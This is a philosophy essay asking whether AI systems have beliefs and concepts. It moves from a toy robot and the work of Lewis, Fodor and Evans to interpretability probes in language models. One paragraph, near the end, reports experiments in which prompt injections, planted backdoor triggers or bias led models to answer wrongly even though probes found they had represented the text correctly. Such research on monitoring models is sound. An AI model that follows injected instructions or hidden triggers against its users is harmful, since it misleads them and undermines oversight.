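### A formula for the robot

The platitudes about human belief would fill a book, but the household robot needs only a few. Suppose that the robot watches the flatmate put the cups away, so that the description needn't say what any message meant, and that there is always one cup in each cupboard. Four kinds of event matter:

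- L: the red cup goes into the left cupboard and the blue cup into the right one, in view of the camera.
- R: the cups go in the other way round.
- A: a request arrives containing the words "red cup".
- B: a request arrives containing the words "blue cup".

The theory has two new terms, "record" and "goal", for two components of the robot that can each be in setting 1 or setting 2. L puts the record in setting 1, and R puts it in setting 2, where it stays until the cups move again. A puts the goal in setting 1, and B puts it in setting 2. After a request, the arm opens the left cupboard if the two settings are the same and the right cupboard if they differ. Replacing the new terms with variables gives the Ramsey sentence:

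∃x ∃y [(L causes x = 1) & (R causes x = 2) & (A causes y = 1) & (B causes y = 2) & (x = y causes the left door to open) & (x ≠ y causes the right door to open)]

In words, there are two components inside the robot, x and y, that have these causes and effects. If T(x, y) stands for everything in the square brackets, we can now define both terms:

- The robot has a record that the red cup is in the left cupboard if and only if ∃x ∃y [T(x, y) & x = 1].
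- The robot has the goal of fetching the red cup if and only if ∃x ∃y [T(x, y) & y = 1].

Neither definition uses "record", "goal", "believes" or "wants" after "if and only if". The definition of the record mentions y only as a component with certain causes and effects. An engineer without the concept of a goal could use a wiring diagram to check whether the robot satisfied that definition.

The first premise of the objection is true of this robot, because a record leads to action only together with a goal. When the record is in setting 1, the robot opens the left cupboard if someone asks for the red cup and the right one if someone asks for the blue cup. The formula still defines both the record and the goal without circularity, so Armstrong's package-deal reply works at least in this small case.

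Extending the formula to everything a person can believe is harder. The robot's record has only two settings, each with its own clause, but the number of propositions is unlimited. Lewis says that belief is a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers, and that the platitudes about belief would generalise over all propositions. This puts propositions into the vocabulary he uses to define belief. He would then need a rule for which inner state goes with which proposition, which would probably have to refer to the parts of the states, as Armstrong's rule does.

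The formula also doesn't show that x represents anything. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use Lewis's method too, if they let the variables stand for whatever inside a person underlies his dispositions, as the molecular structure of a glass underlies its fragility. Someone who denied that inner representations exist could therefore accept the Ramsey sentence for the robot and call x = 1 the basis of a disposition. Lewis's method removes the circle, but it doesn't settle whether having this role gives a state content.

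### Too many states, or none

Lewis thought the detective's story requires exactly one trio to fit it. If two trios fitted equally well, he was inclined to say that the story was false and that "X" named nobody, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. If no trio fitted, "X" would be like "the moon of Venus", which names nothing because Venus has none. The robot's formula can also fail by having more than one fit or none.

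If we keep only the two clauses about the doors, too many pairs satisfy the formula. We can swap x and y, so that what we called the goal becomes the record. We can also reverse the settings of both. The doors then open in the same way, but a robot we described as recording the red cup on the left and wanting the red cup would be described as recording the red cup on the right and wanting the blue one. People's behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect a dry day or may like the rain. The clauses about the camera and the requests remove both ambiguities, because L has to put x in setting 1 and requests don't affect x. A joint definition of belief and purpose therefore has to specify what causes the two states as well as what they cause.

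The full formula can still have too many solutions. Suppose the camera sets one memory chip, this chip sets a second, and the second controls the arm. Both chips have the causes and effects that the formula requires of x. By Lewis's strict standard, the robot would then have no record at all, which can't be right, because copying a record doesn't destroy it. It seems better to count the two chips as one component, or to say that the robot has two records with the same content. Such cases are probably not rare, because a language model may well carry the same information in the activations of several layers.

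Very simple devices also satisfy the formula. Many staircases have a light with a switch at each end, and whether the light is on depends on whether the switches match. If the camera flipped one such switch, the requests flipped the other, and the wires led to the cupboard doors, the device would have a record and a goal by the definitions above. This is no worse than saying that a thermostat has a goal, but it means that the formula defines something much weaker than belief. The formula also doesn't specify how many further clauses a system must satisfy before "belief" is the right word.

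Finally, there may be no solution. If the arm ever jams or the camera misses a cup, some clause is false when read strictly. Lewis therefore lets the terms name whatever comes nearest to fitting the story, provided that one candidate is nearest and that it is near enough. He admits that this kind of nearness is hard to analyse. In a neural network, the difference that L makes may be spread over thousands of numbers that also have other functions. A solution is easy to find if any such spread counts as a component, but there may be none under a stricter standard.

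Lewis writes that mental terms "stand or fall together", since a single story introduces them all. On his method, if nothing in a system comes near enough to fitting that story, none of the terms applies to it. A robot in which nothing played the part of the goal would therefore have no record either, even if some component tracked the cups faithfully.

### Beliefs and idle thoughts

Suppose the robot has a record that the red cup is in the left cupboard, and it works out what it would do if the flatmate swapped the cups. It then has a state that represents the red cup as in the right cupboard. A false belief that the cup was there would have the same content, but the robot is only supposing it. If someone asks for the red cup, the robot should still open the left cupboard.

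Armstrong explains the difference with Ramsey's remark that belief is a map by which we steer. A thought someone merely entertains is also a map, and may be just as detailed, but the person doesn't steer by it. The robot has a third component, z, that represents the swapped arrangement but doesn't influence which door opens. Since z lacks the required effects, it can't take the place of x in the formula.

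This is a problem for anyone who thinks that x gets its content partly from steering the arm, because z would then seem to have no content. Armstrong can reply that the supposition is made of the same Ideas as the robot's records. The elements that stand for the cup and the cupboard get their content from the robot's selective capacities, and they keep it when the robot rearranges them in a supposition. On this account, a system can entertain things it doesn't believe, but a system with no capacity for selective action could not entertain anything, because it would have no Ideas to rearrange.

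Steering needs a careful definition, since many beliefs never affect what anyone does, and suppositions can influence action too. A belief, unlike a supposition, is available to guide the pursuit of whatever goal the system has. A person may believe something about an ancient battle for decades without using it, but it still counts as a belief because it would guide her if she had a suitable goal, such as winning a quiz. After working out what it would do if the cups were swapped, the robot might clear a path to the right-hand cupboard as a precaution, but the supposition doesn't send the arm to the right when someone asks for the red cup.

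The distinction matters for language models because almost everything they represent can affect their text. If the robot is telling a child a story in which the red cup is in the right-hand cupboard, some state presumably keeps the story consistent and so affects the next sentence. We can test whether this state is a belief by changing the goal. When the flatmate interrupts the story to ask for the red cup, a state that belongs to the fiction should no longer affect what the robot does, and the robot should go to the left-hand cupboard.

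Goldstein and Levinstein consider a related requirement that a model with beliefs should tag sentences internally as true or false and use the tags to decide what to output. Some researchers claim to have found such a distinction inside language models, but Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued that the researchers' studies are flawed.

### Half of the package

Goldstein and Levinstein's division between representing the world and being disposed to act on it matches the two halves of the package fairly closely. One of their main pieces of evidence for representation is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

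A probe might detect something that the model doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations to represent a different board. The model's predictions changed to match, and included moves that were illegal on the real board. In another test, they removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, and the model did equally well on those games. Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that the model also relies on a collection of rules of thumb, but the editing experiment is good evidence that it uses its representation of the board.

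They find the evidence on action much less clear. One worry is that a language model can only produce text. They reply that some models control robots, such as Google's PaLM-E, which could pick out a bag of potato chips from the objects on a counter when a user asked for it. They also see no reason why a person who did nothing but send messages should lack beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein take some encouragement from how models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Mei and colleagues found that ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change, but it tended to demand less as a responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that the models can use game theory to deal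 with other agents. The evidence seems weak, because a model that simply reacted to earlier text would also change its offers.

Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools, provide better evidence. They break a task into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the code and wants to satisfy the user. Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications: the goals come from the user, the agent starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and training may have produced competing tendencies instead of coherent goals.

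The robot's goal also comes from the user, since y changes when a request arrives, but y can still serve as the goal in the formula. The formula doesn't require memories from earlier sessions either, only a record that lasts long enough to use. The patchwork is a more serious complication, because if several tendencies compete to determine what the agent does, there may be no state that comes close enough to serving as the goal, or there may be several that fit equally well.

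Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat may be models' sensitivity to rephrasing, which is also a problem for quasi-beliefs. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation might involve a separate agent, much as Chalmers holds of quasi-agents. This fits the formula well, because a single household robot needs only one record and one goal at a time. The second is that a model might have the stable goal of pleasing the user, and its inconsistent statements might be lies rather than changes of belief.

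The second reply faces the ambiguity about the doors. Almost any output could be an attempt to please someone, given suitable beliefs about what pleases them, so outputs alone can't show that a model has this goal. Researchers would need to identify the record independently. They could edit an agent's representation of where a file is, much as Li and colleagues edited a model's representation of an Othello board, and then give the agent different tasks. If the representation functions as a belief, the edit should send the agent to the wrong place on tasks that require the file, without affecting its behavior on other tasks.

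Othello-GPT seems to have belief at most, and not purpose. It represents the board, but it uses this representation only to predict the next move. No request can make it play to lose or count the black pieces. One could say that, like a thermostat, it has a fixed goal, which is to predict legal moves. But nothing in it corresponds to y in the robot's formula, because nothing varies independently of the board and combines with it to determine the output. If a system can't have belief or purpose without the other, Othello-GPT has neither.

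It is harder to say whether Othello-GPT's states have content. On Armstrong's account, simple concepts depend on selective action and selective action depends on purpose, so content depends on purpose too, and the case that Othello-GPT's states have it is weak. Most of the theories of representation that Goldstein and Levinstein survey don't mention purpose. Their criteria include whether an inner state carries information about the world and whether it influences the output, and Othello-GPT does well on both. On these theories, the model has a map of the board that is right or wrong about each square, although it never uses the map to pursue one goal or another.

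A system with only the other half is harder to imagine. A robot with no record of where the red cup is could still open one cupboard after another until it found it. But to stop, the robot would need some state that changed when the cup came into view. Without that state, it would open cupboards forever, and we would have no reason to say that it was looking for a red cup.

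## Whether selecting things is enough for having a concept

The household robot can pick out the red cup because it is red, and on Armstrong's theory, having a simple concept is just having a capacity of this kind. Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), argues that no such capacity could amount to having a concept. He rejects the view, which he attributes to almost every English-speaking philosopher of mind in the twentieth century, that having a concept consists in certain abilities, chiefly sorting things and drawing inferences. Psychologists tend to assume something similar when they test whether a child has a concept by checking whether she can tell the things it applies to from everything else.

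On Fodor's own view, someone has the concept of a dog if she can think about dogs as such, whether or not she can recognise one. The words "as such" matter because, if dogs happen to be Granny's favourite animals, a person could think about Granny's favourite animals without having the concept of a dog.

### Triangles and trilaterals

Suppose all dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone who has the concept of a barker, but not of a dog, could sort dogs from everything else. We could find out which concept he was using by asking how he would sort a silent dog or a barking fox. Armstrong's reply about hearts and lungs works in much the same way, so Fodor needs a pair of concepts that no possible case could separate.

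He chooses triangles and closed trilaterals, which are closed figures with three straight sides. Every triangle must be a closed trilateral, and every closed trilateral must have three angles. (The letter Z has three straight strokes and only two corners, but it isn't closed.) His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that having the concept of a triangle consists in being able to sort triangles from everything else.
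2. All possible triangles are closed trilaterals, and vice versa, so sorting by either concept produces the same piles.
3. But someone could have the concept of a triangle and lack the concept of a trilateral.
4. So the piles don't determine which concept a person has, even if we include the piles she would have made in other circumstances.
5. To show that she has the concept of a triangle, she must therefore sort the figures *as triangles*, which means sorting them according to that concept.
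6. Nobody can sort according to a concept without already having it.
7. So anyone who explains having the concept by the ability to sort has assumed what he set out to explain.

Fodor doesn't claim that this proves the sorting view to be impossible, only that the view is clearly false.

Erenfryd (2021), in *Pragmatismo de conceptos y circularidad*, objects that the argument treats sorting as enough to single out a concept. A philosopher could hold that sorting is only one of several things a person must be able to do to have a concept. Someone who can't tell triangles from squares may lack the concept of a triangle, even if telling them apart is only part of having it. This is a good defence of philosophers who also require inferences, but it doesn't help Armstrong, who wanted selection alone to give a simple concept its content.

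### A cause in place of a criterion

Armstrong can deny that sorting things as triangles requires having the concept first. Saying that someone sorts figures "because they are triangles" may give her reason, which she can't have without the concept, or it may give only the cause. The apple-sorting machine treats large apples differently because they are large, and nothing in it has to think of an apple as large beforehand. A theory of concepts that mentions only causes therefore doesn't presuppose the concepts it is meant to explain.

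Fodor discusses this ambiguity in Christopher Peacocke's account of the concept that "and" expresses. Peacocke had proposed that a person has this concept if she finds certain inferences compelling because of their form: from "p and q" to "p", from "p and q" to "q", and from "p" together with "q" to "p and q". Fodor replies that if the form is merely the cause, she might accept the inferences by reflex or because of some rare disease, without having the concept, and that if the form is her reason, she must already understand "and".

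Armstrong faces the same choice. He avoids the circularity by relying on causes, but reflexes have causes too. His second-order capacities exclude the simplest reflexes, since nobody can hold back a knee jerk and use it later, but they may not exclude everything that falls short of a concept.

The causal reply helps explain how responding to triangles differs from responding to trilaterals, even though every possible triangle is a trilateral. One machine could find triangles by counting corners and another by counting sides. They would sort complete figures in exactly the same way. But if someone rubbed out the middle of each side, only the corner-counting machine would still respond, and if someone rubbed out the corners instead, only the side-counting machine would. So different properties cause the two responses. The concept of a trilateral contains the concept of a side, and the concept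 of a triangle presumably contains that of an angle. These are different concepts, since figures such as the letter Z have different numbers of sides and angles.

Fodor's other examples pair water with H₂O, and two with the only even prime. In each pair, at least one concept is complex, and a person could lack it by lacking one of its parts, such as the concept of hydrogen. Armstrong requires a selective capacity only for simple concepts, so these examples don't refute him. Fodor would probably reply that far fewer concepts have parts than philosophers suppose, and that the concept of a triangle may be simple. Even so, the concept of a closed trilateral would be complex, which is enough to distinguish it from the concept of a triangle.

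Two simple concepts of the same property would be harder for Armstrong to account for. Suppose the robot can select round things with its camera and, in a dark cupboard, with pressure sensors in its gripper, but nothing inside it connects the two capacities. It might register a jar as round by touch, then fail to find it when someone turns on the light and asks for the thing that looks round. Roundness causes both responses, so with the causal reply we can identify the property but can't tell whether the robot has one concept of it or two. To have one concept, the robot would seem to need a way to get from either state to the other, which is a simple form of inference.

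This problem extends beyond Armstrong. *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* (2004) argues that Fodor's own theory of content is open to the objections he raises against sorting. One possible reason is that Fodor thinks a symbol gets its content from a lawful connection with a property, and a law that connects a symbol with triangles would seem to connect it with trilaterals too. Fodor can reply that the two concepts differ as symbols, but then Armstrong can reply that the robot's two capacities differ as mechanisms.

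Fodor gave an earlier version of the argument in 1994. Chrisley, in *Individuating Concepts*, replied that two people who sort figures alike may still differ in what they say. Someone who sorts by corners might answer "it has three corners" when asked why a figure belongs in the pile. We could use this test on the robot, since it can talk. But to give a reductive account, we would have to describe its answer without relying on what the words mean. Chrisley can avoid this difficulty because he thinks we can explain concepts by behaviour without reducing them to it.

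### Husserl's regress

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, raised a different problem about circularity in his *Logical Investigations*, against the theory that people acquire general concepts by noticing how things resemble each other and ignoring how they differ. Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, argues that Husserl's objection also applies to deep convolutional networks, which classify images by scanning for small patterns and combining these into larger ones. Many of these networks have pooling units, which replace several neighbouring outputs with a single summary. Lopes follows the philosopher Cameron Buckner in thinking that pooling performs the kind of abstraction the old theory described, because it preserves what several versions of a pattern have in common and discards details such as exact position.

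Imagine a very small classifier that reduces each picture to two numbers:

| Picture | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| red cup | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| red towel | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| blue cup | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If we treat the numbers as positions on a map, the red cup is 0.8 away from the towel and from the blue cup, so it is equally similar to both. It resembles the towel in colour and the blue cup in shape, but we can't learn this from the distances.

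Pointing to other pictures near the red cup and the towel, such as a red book and a red curtain, does not by itself explain the resemblance in colour, because these things resemble each other in several ways. A towel, a book and a curtain all have straight edges, for example. So we have to say in which respect this larger group is alike, and if we can only point to more resemblances, the same question arises again, which is the regress. We could stop it by saying that all these things share one colour, red, but Husserl thought this would be circular, because we would be relying on the concept we were trying to derive from resemblances.

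Real networks use far more numbers. The network that started the deep learning boom in 2012 had 4,096 in its last hidden layer, and its designers took a smaller distance between two images' lists to mean that the network represented the images as more similar. Lopes concludes that such a network can at best represent things as red-like or cup-like. That would be a problem for reasoning. If all cups are breakable and this is a cup, it follows that this is breakable, but that doesn't follow if this is merely cup-like.

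Lopes proposes adding a second system to the network. The network would learn from similarities, while the second system would contain discrete symbols and the means to express "all", "not" and "the same as". When the network's activity came close enough to the pattern it had learned for cups, it would settle into a stable state and trigger the symbol for a cup. This step would involve no reasoning, and Lopes describes it as purely causal. The symbol would stand for cups, not for cup-like things, and the second system could use it in logical inferences.

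The regress seems to be a problem for describing a network only in terms of similarity, more than for the network itself. Another unit in the small classifier could switch on whenever the first number was above 0.5, whatever the second number was. It would be on for the red cup and the towel and off for the blue cup. Training could produce this unit by correcting the network's errors, even if nothing in the network already represented what the red things had in common. If redness makes the first number high, Armstrong can say that the unit selects red things. The pictures are then alike in the relevant respect because of a property that causes the response, so we need no further resemblances.

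Lopes's solution seems to rely on a similar move. If a purely causal process can give a symbol the content "cup", it isn't clear why another causal process couldn't give that content to a unit in the network.

The unit in the small classifier is also either on or off, so discreteness can't be the whole explanation. The difference must be in what a system can do with the symbol, such as combine it with "all" and "not".

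Lopes quotes an example from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis that supports the same conclusion. A network can learn to recognise pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter very accurately, but it treats them as a category of similar pictures and has no idea that Jeter is an athlete or a human being. We can grant that the network selects Jeter and still think it lacks a concept of him.

### Brandom's parrot

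Robert Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Even if the parrot is as reliable as a person, Brandom denies that it has the concept of red, because it draws no inferences from what it says. It doesn't conclude that the thing is coloured, and it sees no conflict between "That's red" and "That's green all over".

Erenfryd, who defends a view close to Brandom's, describes a learner who at first, much like the parrot, only makes noises that sound like sentences. Other people correct these noises, and the learner gradually comes to produce them in the right circumstances and to move from one to another as competent speakers do. Erenfryd thinks the learner then has the concepts. Since the training starts with noises and corrections, the learner doesn't need the concepts beforehand.

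Fodor would say that the circle returns, because a person can't draw an inference without understanding its premises and conclusion. *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* replies that functional or computational definitions, which Fodor did much to develop, easily avoid this circle for words like "and". Lewis's method shows how such a definition could work. We could define a conjunction as any state that arises when two others are present and tends to produce each of them. A system could have such a state without any part of it first understanding "and".

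Fodor also asks which inferences a concept requires. If the concept of a tree requires every inference a person would draw about trees, then hardly any two people share it, because almost everyone has some odd belief about trees. If it requires only some, we need a principle for picking them out. Fodor thinks this would require distinguishing what is true by virtue of meaning from what is merely true, and that nobody has managed to do so.

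A weaker requirement avoids this choice. We could say that a system has a concept only if it can use the relevant state in some inferences, without requiring any particular ones. The parrot would still fail this requirement. Two people with very different beliefs about trees could share the concept of a tree, because selection would determine what a simple concept is a concept of, and the same kind of thing guides both people's selections.

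The classifier that labelled pictures "wolf" when there was snow resembles the parrot, since it does nothing else with the label. A text-only language model is closer to the opposite case, since it readily infers that a red cup is coloured and not green all over but has never selected a cup by its colour. Colour-blind people are somewhere in between. Fodor observes that on the sorting view they plausibly can't have the concept of red, but many know a lot about red things and talk about them sensibly.

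### Recombining concepts

Gareth Evans proposed a further requirement, the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G. If the robot can think that the red cup is in the left cupboard and that the towel is wet, it must also be able to think that the red cup is wet. It doesn't have to believe this or ever have occasion to think it. Philosophers usually make an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as "the towel is a prime number".

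Fodor relies on a similar observation about people, that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. He regards this as a psychological law that any theory of concepts has to explain, whereas Evans treats generality as a condition on having thoughts at all.

The simple robot in the Ramsey sentence fails Evans's test. Its record has one setting for the red cup on the left and the blue cup on the right, and another for the reverse. The robot can't represent both cups in the left cupboard, or the towel there. Although we can describe each setting with a sentence about the red cup, no part of the record stands for the red cup alone. The Ramsey sentence may define a kind of record, but it doesn't give the robot the concepts we use to describe that record.

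Fodor also uses recombination as an argument against sorting. Nobody can recognise every dog, since some dogs died long ago and others look too much like cats, so a sorting theory can require at most that people recognise good examples in favourable conditions. But these conditions don't combine, and Fodor's example is an imaginary bird called the night-flying bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers at night, while this bird may be easiest to recognise by a song it sings only after dark. So someone who can recognise blue things and night-fliers may be unable to recognise a night-flying bluebird, although she can easily think about one.

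This is a serious problem for a theory that requires a sorting ability for every concept. Armstrong requires one only for simple concepts, and a thought about night-flying bluebirds can get its content from its parts. But the example shows that the ability to select things doesn't explain how concepts recombine. A creature could have one capacity to select blue things and another to select things that fly at night without being able to represent a single bird as both. Something has to join the two elements, and how a language model might do this is a question about whole propositions.

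Evans's generality constraint concerns what a system can think. The reversal curse is a failure of recall, so it doesn't by itself show that a model violates the constraint. A model that can't recall a fact in reverse may well be able to represent the reversed fact when it appears in the prompt.

Wang and Sun conjecture that a model has two unconnected representations of the same person, which bears more directly on the constraint. If they are right, the facts in a model's weights fall short of generality in one respect, because the element that stands for a person in one position can't be used in the other.

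Othello-GPT handled an opening move absent from its training data, so it can presumably represent combinations of pieces it was not trained on. But it can only combine squares with three states (black, white and empty).

A more direct test would use invented names and properties. Researchers could train a model on some pairings, withhold others, and then ask the model what would follow if a withheld pairing were true. The model couldn't answer by repeating a sentence from its training data. It also wouldn't need to believe the pairing, which fits the generality constraint because the constraint doesn't require belief.

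### Two kinds of computation

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, offers a way to understand why a system might be good at selecting things but bad at recombining them. A basic image network learns to respond to one set of pictures with "train" and to another with "cherry". How it should respond to pictures of trains has almost no bearing on how it should respond to pictures of cherries. Shea calls such computation content-specific, because the right step depends on what each representation is about. In non-content-specific computation, a system processes all its representations by the same principle, whatever they are about.

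The robot could infer "the cup is coloured" from "the cup is red", perhaps using a connection that it learned for red in particular. It could also infer "the cup is dirty" from "if the cup is in the dishwasher, it is dirty" and "the cup is in the dishwasher". In the second case, it could use the same rule for any other pair of statements with this form, including statements about things it had never heard of.

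Shea applies his distinction to the patterns of activation that represent things, not to the arithmetic that produces them. He uses this to answer the objection that every neural network follows a common principle, since its units multiply numbers by weights and add them up in the same way for every picture. A basic network can use the same arithmetic throughout and still have to learn separately what to do with trains and with cherries.

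A trained network responds quickly, but it needs many examples, and learning something new can destroy what it learned before. Some game-playing systems therefore add a memory that stores each screen they encounter and the reward that followed. When the system encounters a new screen, it finds similar ones in memory and averages their rewards, giving more weight to the closest matches. This works with any screens, and the system can use a new entry after a single encounter, but searching the memory takes longer as it grows.

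Shea argues that human concepts take part in both kinds of computation and connect them. For instance, a person's concept of a dog helps her recognise one and expect it to bark, and she can use the same concept in a general rule of reasoning. If recognition and reasoning used unrelated representations, she could recognise a dog without being able to apply what she had worked out about dogs.

Language models seem to have a similar division between their weights and their prompts. A fact in the weights may work like a trained response, so that learning to complete "Tom Cruise's mother is" doesn't prepare a model to complete the sentence about her son. A fact in the prompt is more like an entry in the game-player's memory. The robot can use the flatmate's message about the cup without any change to its weights, and could presumably use a message about a towel in the same way. An attention head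 that fetched whatever name stood in a certain position would perform a non-content-specific computation.

However, success with facts in a prompt doesn't prove that a model uses a common principle. It could have learned many specific responses that cover most requests. Researchers could check whether it uses the same mechanism for familiar names and meaningless ones. If a model used different mechanisms for cups and for towels, its apparent generality might not extend to less familiar objects.

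### What selection contributes

Suppose the flatmate tells the robot not to wash red things with white ones, and then hands it a basket of laundry. The robot has to notice that one of the towels is red, which requires a selective capacity. It also has to apply the rule and conclude that the towel should stay out of the white wash. Even if it has previously selected only red cups, it must be able to combine red with towels and washing.

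A parrot trained to say "That's red" could pick out the towel but wouldn't apply the rule. A text-only language model could apply the rule to a towel that someone described as red, but it couldn't find the red towel in the basket. The robot can do the whole task if the state that redness causes through its camera is also the state it uses in reasoning, or if it reliably connects the two. The robot with two unrelated ways of detecting roundness lacked this connection.

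Selection ties one element of the robot's thinking to a property of the towel. Inference and recombination let the robot use that element in thoughts about other things, but they wouldn't by themselves make it stand for red. Many simple rules about colours would still hold if we swapped "red" and "green" throughout, for example that red and green are both colours and that nothing is red and green all over. The robot's response to the towel would distinguish the two colours.

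Prinz and Clark, in *Putting Concepts to Work*, go further in connecting thought with action. They object that Fodor's theory allows for a thinker that never does anything, and argue that in naturally evolved creatures thinking is always about doing. This may be true of animals but not of everything that could have concepts. A language model didn't evolve to find food or avoid predators, so we can't assume that its states get their content the way an animal's do.

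A colour-blind person can ask someone else which towel is red, and he seems to mean the same colour as everyone else when he asks. Some selection of red things therefore matters to his concept, but other people do most of it for him. If a text-only model has a concept of red, that concept may depend even more on people's eyesight.

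## From active concepts to whole propositions in a language model

A robot that can select red things and tell left from right must still combine these abilities to record that the red cup is in the left cupboard. Chalmers raises the same issue about language models. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a list of active concepts doesn't show which.

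Researchers can already list active concepts using a sparse auto-encoder, a small network that learns to re-express a model's activations using only a few units from a very large stock. Chalmers describes one for the model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, only about 100 of which were active at a time. Slightly under half of the units seemed interpretable. One became active at mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified the corresponding activity, the model started talking obsessively about the bridge.

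Some units may correspond to propositions, but Chalmers rules out a separate unit for every proposition. A thousand things and a thousand properties make a million simple propositions, even without "not" or "if". So a model has to build most of its propositions from parts.

### The binding problem

Suppose the flatmate's message activates the concepts red, blue, left and right in the household robot. These concepts are consistent with the red cup being on the left and the blue one on the right, or the other way round. The difficulty of representing which concepts go together is called the binding problem.

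If each concept is a vector (a list of numbers) and the robot simply adds the four vectors up, it gets the same total for both arrangements. One solution is to add a shared tag to the concepts that belong together. With two tags, t₁ and t₂, the arrangements become:

- red + t₁, left + t₁, blue + t₂, right + t₂
- red + t₁, right + t₁, blue + t₂, left + t₂

The tags help only while the four vectors stay separate. Both lines add up to red + blue + left + right + 2t₁ + 2t₂, so the arrangement is lost again. A language model can keep the vectors separate because it has activations at every word of the text.

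Models seem to use something like tags. Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 study in which Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that, on certain tasks, language models add "binding ID" vectors to their representations of things and of those things' attributes, in a part of the activation space that serves this purpose.

### Propositional probes

The first probes for whole propositions used encoded sentences instead of tags. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used texts that first state what several beakers contain and then describe what happens to them. To find out what a model represented about the second beaker, the researchers wrote an English sentence for each of its possible states and encoded the sentences with a language model. They then averaged the activations at the words that had introduced the beaker, and a trained classifier chose the sentence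 that best fitted this average. This method can work only for propositions that someone has written out beforehand.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, assembled propositions from parts instead. They first released the work in June 2024. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their method runs roughly as follows:

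1. One probe looks for names in the activations at each word and finds "Greg" and "Laura". Another looks for occupations and finds "nurse" and "physicist".
2. The method then compares the activations at these words, using only the part of the activation space that carries the tags, which they call the binding subspace.
3. It joins each name to the occupation with the most similar tag and outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

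Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tags are (0.9, 0.1) for "Greg", (0.8, 0.2) for "nurse" and (0.1, 0.9) for "physicist". Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.74 between "Greg" and "nurse" but only 0.18 between "Greg" and "physicist".

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple texts made from templates, but the probes also worked on versions of the texts rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than a particular string of words.

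They also tested models whose answers did not match the text because the text contained hostile instructions (a prompt injection), because someone had planted a trigger during training (a backdoor), or because of gender bias. In all three settings, the decoded propositions still matched the text. For example, when the text says that Greg is the nurse, a biased model might answer that Laura is, while the probes on its activations yield WorksAs(Greg, nurse). Feng and colleagues conclude that models often give wrong answers about input they have represented correctly.

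The method uses a fixed set of predicates and properties. It seems to choose the predicate from the kind of word that the probe finds, so that an occupation yields "works as" and a country yields "lives in". It could therefore produce "Greg lives in Italy" from a text in which Greg hates Italy. The similarity between two tags also has no direction, so it can link a name to an occupation but can't distinguish "Greg loves Laura" from "Laura loves Greg".

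Their example also describes a fixed situation, whereas cups move. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects go into and out of seven boxes. The researchers trained 100 probes, one for each object, and found that the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B do not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. In particular, the hidden states at the last word did not encode the complete state of the boxes.

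This doesn't contradict Feng and colleagues, whose probes examine each word separately. A model could work out where an object is when that information is needed, without ever compiling a complete inventory. But we couldn't expect to find everything the robot represents about the kitchen in one vector.

Such probes can also score well without detecting what is in a box. If each of the seven boxes holds three objects, probes that always output "not present" for a given box would be correct for 18 of the 21 objects, or 86%.

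### Truth directions and negation

Binding does not solve Chalmers's original problem, because "kill" goes with "humans" in both instructions. The instructions differ in the word "not", which has also been a problem for research on truth directions. A truth direction is a pattern in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. The simplest way to look for one is to give a model many true and false statements, average its activations for each kind, and subtract the false average from the true one. Researchers then check whether new true statements lie further along this direction than new false ones.

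In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on the activations for affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2024 that these classifiers did not generalize to negated statements, so they were not detecting truth in general. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews this work.

Bürger and colleagues later offered the explanation that models have two truth directions. One separates true sentences from false ones whatever their form, and the other depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. The table simplifies this with invented numbers for a robot that has been told the red cup is on the left.

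| Statement about the red cup | Truth | General direction | Direction that depends on "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is on the left | true | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| It is on the right | false | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| It is not on the right | true | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| It is not on the left | false | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The second direction indicates whether the sentence would be true without its "not". Training a probe on only the first two rows doesn't require it to separate the two directions, so it could use their sum, which would misclassify both negated statements. A probe trained on all four rows would have to rely on the general direction, which Bürger and colleagues report also holds for new statements and unfamiliar topics.

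Other results also favour a general direction. Marks and Tegmark argued in 2024 that large enough models have a clear linear structure for truth, which carries over from one set of statements to another. They could also make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse, by changing its activations. Friedman and Duede cite this study and a 2025 one by Bao and colleagues as evidence that researchers can overcome many of the earlier problems, though they see no consensus on whether models have beliefs.

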